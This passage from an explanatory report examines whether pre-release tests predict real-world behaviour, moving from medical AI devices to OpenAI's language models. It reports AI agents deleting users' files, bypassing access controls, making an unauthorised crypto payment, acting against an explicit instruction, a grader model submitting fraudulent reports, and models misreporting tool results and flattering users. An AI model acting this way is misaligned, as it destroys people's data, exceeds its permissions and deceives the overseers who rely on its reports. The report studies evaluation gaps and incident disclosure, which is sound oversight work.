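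Tests elsewhere gave results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined external tests of five Epic models. The figures below are the same kind of ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined |
|---|---|---|
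| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

Epic's own test results predicted later performance very well for deterioration but poorly for sepsis and missed appointments. All 11 hospital sites in the sepsis comparison scored below Epic's range. The end-of-life result is less clear, because two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and the third, of 215,731 older adults, found a score of 0.82.

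#### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, just after each had started using it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

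This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to average performance, but less so to performance at any single hospital. The average figures probably held up in part because the outside researchers used the same definition of sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

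A model can also get a good ranking score in a study that leaves out some patients. This model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't ready, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers also didn't measure whether the new model saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

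### Devices approved first in Europe

A notified body missed the PIP implant fraud, but one case can't show whether government reviewers do better on average. A rough comparison is possible between the EU, where private notified bodies certify devices, and the United States, where the FDA reviews them.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of those approved first in the EU had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for EU-first devices (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

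The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewer. The EU-first group of 232 includes 103 devices that the FDA had not approved. Some may have had faults that the FDA would have caught, while others may have come from companies with no interest in the American market. Manufacturers also choose where to launch first, and they may take their riskiest ideas to Europe to avoid long American trials. The median delay between the two approvals was 36 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval and one month for those that went through 510(k), according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts and Recalls*. The count of safety problems also includes software upgrades that fixed faults, as TechNewsLit reported, so it has the same weakness as the recall studies.

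The two systems also demanded different evidence. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied heart stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and found that doctors learned useful information from the longer American trials. They weighed this benefit against the harm from delay and estimated that American requirements were about right, while Europe would have gained from more testing. In a summary for LSE, they put the best length for trials at 16 to 17 months or more beyond the old European requirements, and advised caution in applying this to other products. Their result supports stricter evidence requirements, which either a notified body or a government could apply. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices.

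Outsiders can't easily get the European data needed to separate the two explanations. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes researchers who asked the makers of 192 devices under British safety alerts for details, including the clinical data behind the devices' European approval. Four makers provided them. None of these comparisons concerns AI, so they are only indirect evidence about who should assess it.

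### What a convincing test would need

Ideally, a regulator would choose at random which AI devices require a prospective study, then compare patient outcomes between devices with and without that requirement. Random choice would make the two groups roughly similar in hardware, company size and everything else.

Recalls are too rare to be the main outcome. If prospective studies cut the share of devices with a recall from 6% to 3%, researchers would need about 750 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 1,500 is more than the number of AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Measuring each device's accuracy in use would be better because it needs far fewer devices. Each manufacturer would first have to state how accurate its device would be, for which patients and by what definition of the disease. Independent doctors would then review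 a sample of all cases, including those the device had classed as healthy, and record which software version had analysed each one.

The closest evidence so far on whether review before sale prevents harm comes from a natural experiment. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses patents, health insurance claims and FDA records to compare established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with those for which it did not. Severe adverse events did not increase after the FDA relaxed its rules. They fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability, which suggests that product standards and the threat of lawsuits can sometimes replace review before sale.

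This is a real challenge to the case for stricter review, but the evidence is not clear-cut. In Rogers' earlier results, described in ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), hospitalisations rose but deaths did not when the FDA moved devices out of its highest risk class. Serious events fell when it moved devices from the middle class to the lowest. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the adverse-event results for devices leaving the highest class mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also chose which types to relax, and presumably picked those it understood well. Few AI devices are as well understood, and liability does little to discipline a manufacturer if patients never learn that its software missed their disease.

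If the FDA decided to require prospective studies, it could phase in the requirement over several years as something closer to a proper experiment. It could randomly choose which types of AI device had to comply first and check the accuracy of all types during the phase-in.

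## Predicted and actual behaviour of language models

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave, then release it and measure how often it does. A popular chatbot has enough conversations to check such a forecast within weeks, whereas recalls of AI medical devices are rare and slow to appear. OpenAI has published the most detailed comparison of this kind, covering its own models.

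### Direction, rate and harm

Predictive validity is how well a result obtained before release forecasts what happens afterwards. Suppose a chatbot encourages users to depend on it in an unhealthy way in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the developer is about to replace the model behind it. The developer might want to forecast:

- the direction of change, meaning whether the new model will do this more or less often
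- the rate, such as 12 or 30 replies in every 100,000
- the harm, meaning how many people will be worse off, and how badly.

A test can be good at one of these and poor at another. A developer can choose between two versions of a model from the direction alone, but needs the rate to judge whether a problem is tolerable, because 12 in 100,000 could be acceptable when 30 is not. Even an exact rate doesn't determine the harm, since one bad reply to somebody in a crisis can do more damage than a thousand to people testing the chatbot for fun.

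### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes details that identify the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.
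3. An AI grader checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

The new model is given the same mixture of homework, gossip and coding problems that users bring to the old one, so nobody has to invent test questions. The simulated conversations also contained far fewer signs that the model was being tested than ordinary evaluations do.

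The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for example by inventing facts.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't adjust the new forecasts to fit the results, but it did not make them strictly before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in its comparison figures, and both corrections made its method look less impressive.

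### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

OpenAI already tested its models with "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. It has these prompts for nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the real rate of misbehaviour in one of these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

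Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no direction of change. Without these cases, the simulation had a much smaller advantage, being right nine times out of ten against seven for the prompts. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right, against 16 for the prompts.

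The rates were harder to predict. The figures below are for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
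| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, only two more than a developer would have got by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The other five forecasts were all too low, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than being too high.

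Williams and colleagues also report a strong correlation, 0.91, between predicted and actual rates across three releases. This is probably mostly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

In their formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the actual counts. On average, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. This score gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so one or two categories can determine which forecast does better. The simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption if the category for invented facts had been left out, and would have fallen much further behind it without the category for misreported tools.

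The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is the best argument for the method, because developers mostly need forecasts to anticipate changes. The simulation's overall score was also better than that of the challenging prompts, by a margin that just reached statistical significance. But the researchers say this doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

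### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model works. To separate these causes, the researchers took real GPT-5.4 conversations and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again. If the simulation were perfect, the rates of misbehaviour would have stayed about the same, but in several categories they didn't. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21.

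The likely cause was a technical difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. OpenAI has since addressed this, so later forecasts may well be more accurate. But changing the method makes its track record harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much in between.

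Users' conversations also shift over time. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions explain some of this. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

#### What the sample left out

The study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. The main forecasts also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a row, each changing the files or websites it is working with, so its sessions are much harder to replay than chats.

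The researchers tried to solve this by having another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model could draw on the original session, the code and past tool responses, a second model could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging, but a realistic simulation may not predict how often an agent will make a particular mistake, such as deleting the wrong file.

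Like any test of limited size, the simulation will also miss most very rare failures.

#### Bad replies and harmed people

The study measures behaviour rather than harm. A grader can mark a reply as encouraging emotional reliance, but the study does not check whether the user became more isolated. The grader judges only the latest reply, so it might give the same mark to a first lapse and to the hundredth in a long, damaging relationship. Safeguards around a model may also block some bad replies before anyone reads them.

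Using the same graders before and after release creates another weakness. If the graders overlook a subtle kind of deception, they will overlook it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. Independent people would have to label a sample of the real conversations to rule this out.

OpenAI came slightly closer to measuring harm by having AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then assess whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. A worsening mood is still a poor measure of harm, because a flattering chatbot can harm users while keeping them happy.

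### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside assessors usually have no access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models.

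The forecasts missed the actual rates by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misleading behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

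An outsider could use this method to notice large differences between models, and to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. It also contains nothing like the long tasks that people now give to agents. An outsider with early access to a model could make a forecast, but only the developer has the real conversations needed to check it.

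### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had several kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check before release | What it indicated |
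|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of real users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not yet include this work. A few testers had unfavourable impressions of one update, but it had done well in tests and trials, and the company released it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

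The trial may even have correctly predicted that users would like the new model, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their approval as evidence that the model was good for them. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The trial used the same kind of ratings, so it partly measured how well the training had worked. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

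Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer that tests changes only separately can miss such an effect, as Boeing's regulators did when they received information about MCAS piece by piece.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The problem became clear within a weekend of real use, after weeks or months of preparation had not revealed it. OpenAI could find it this quickly because it was common and easy to see. If the update had slowly made a few lonely users more dependent on the model, a weekend of monitoring would probably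 not have detected it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a release, even if they are hard to measure. It also planned to test some updates with volunteers first and to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers.

Giving testers' impressions more weight is reasonable, but this case is weak evidence that those impressions predict problems, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had doubts about models that turned out well.

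Having a specific test for a problem doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of how often it will occur. In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI had a category for emotional reliance, but the actual rate was three times the forecast, a difference of about 2,150 cases per 10 million replies.

### What OpenAI expected of its agents

In the GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI based this prediction on simulations of its staff using the model for coding. The prediction came true almost immediately, but it was partly an observation, because staff were already using the model and the company had seen a similar increase in real sessions.

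In one example in the card, an employee allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up, which may have erased unsaved work. OpenAI wrote that such behaviour remained rare in absolute terms, and advised people to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks.

The same card reports a less alarming result from a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described the newer model as still "strong" in this respect. If the score is the share of tasks in which the model avoided the mistake, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%.

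Within a week, users reported that the model had deleted their files and databases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his Mac, said he had lost almost all the files on it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". He said that, most commonly, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake, on computers where the user had turned off the usual protections.

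The card was right about the kind of problem and its direction. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was right about the rate, because there are only a handful of reports, and outsiders don't know how many sessions there were or how many users lost files without complaining. The card also warns that results from OpenAI's staff don't directly measure the risk to outside customers. OpenAI's engineers may have had backups and colleagues to help them, whereas a customer working alone could lose years of files. The card is also long and technical, and its warnings do little for users who never read it, even when they are accurate.

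#### Incidents found months later

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical.

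In another case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card 13 days later but discovered the payment only in September. The card includes an example of similar behaviour, in which the model used login details without permission. But OpenAI completed its assessment without knowing about the payment, which had happened in its own tests. Reading the existing records would have helped more than a better forecasting method.

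OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its training and evaluation sessions and blocked models from using the live internet during them. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. Forecasts that rely on AI graders have the same potential weakness, although the GPT-5.4 study used different graders.

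Most of these incidents can't be used to test a system card's forecasts, because a card describes a model that the company is about to release, and many of the agents were internal models or still in testing. The same is true of the Hugging Face attack.

#### A failure that internal use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on very long tasks. When a limited group of staff used it, OpenAI saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

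In one of these failures, the agent posted something externally after someone told it not to, because the task seemed to call for it. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a commentary by an engineer who specialises in checking systems against their requirements, points out that OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered this situation. Under those rules, an explicit instruction from the user takes priority, and the model should ask before it does something irreversible. The engineer objects that OpenAI's report never traces the failure back to these rules. If it had, readers could see whether the company had no test for the rule or had a test that the model passed.

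The staged release worked better here than the tests did, because a small group of employees encountered the problem first and OpenAI could withdraw the model from them without affecting the public. But internal use can still cause harm outside the company when an agent has internet access, so it is not a safe substitute for testing.

### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before release to reliably predict how useful or risky a model is in practice. OpenAI's record supports this, but the gap has several causes that need different remedies. A test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update. For calculator hacking, OpenAI already had a measure but needed a more faithful simulation. In the case of the cryptocurrency payment, somebody needed to look at the logs.

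The gap is also smaller for some purposes than for others. OpenAI could predict fairly well whether a common misbehaviour would increase substantially, and its warning about destructive coding agents was useful. There is much less evidence about predictions of rare failures and of harm. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such estimates are closer to what a regulator needs than a count of bad replies, but finding out whether they are accurate could take many years.

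No published study seems to have tracked a large number of models from test results to later incidents, as researchers have done with medical devices and recalls. Allmendinger and colleagues linked thousands of AI incidents to companies' warnings to investors, but those warnings contain no test results. Incident databases also depend on what journalists and users notice. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records the deletions as an incident because users actually lost data, but such an entry can't show how many people used the model without trouble.

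To connect a test with an incident, a researcher needs to know the model's exact set-up and how many similar sessions went well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as records of tool use and the model's written reasoning, and give it to investigators on request. Developers have usually published more about their models' test results than about what went wrong later. OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents as well as "misalignment properties of our models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). If other developers did the same and included the number of sessions, researchers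 could start to measure which tests predict incidents.
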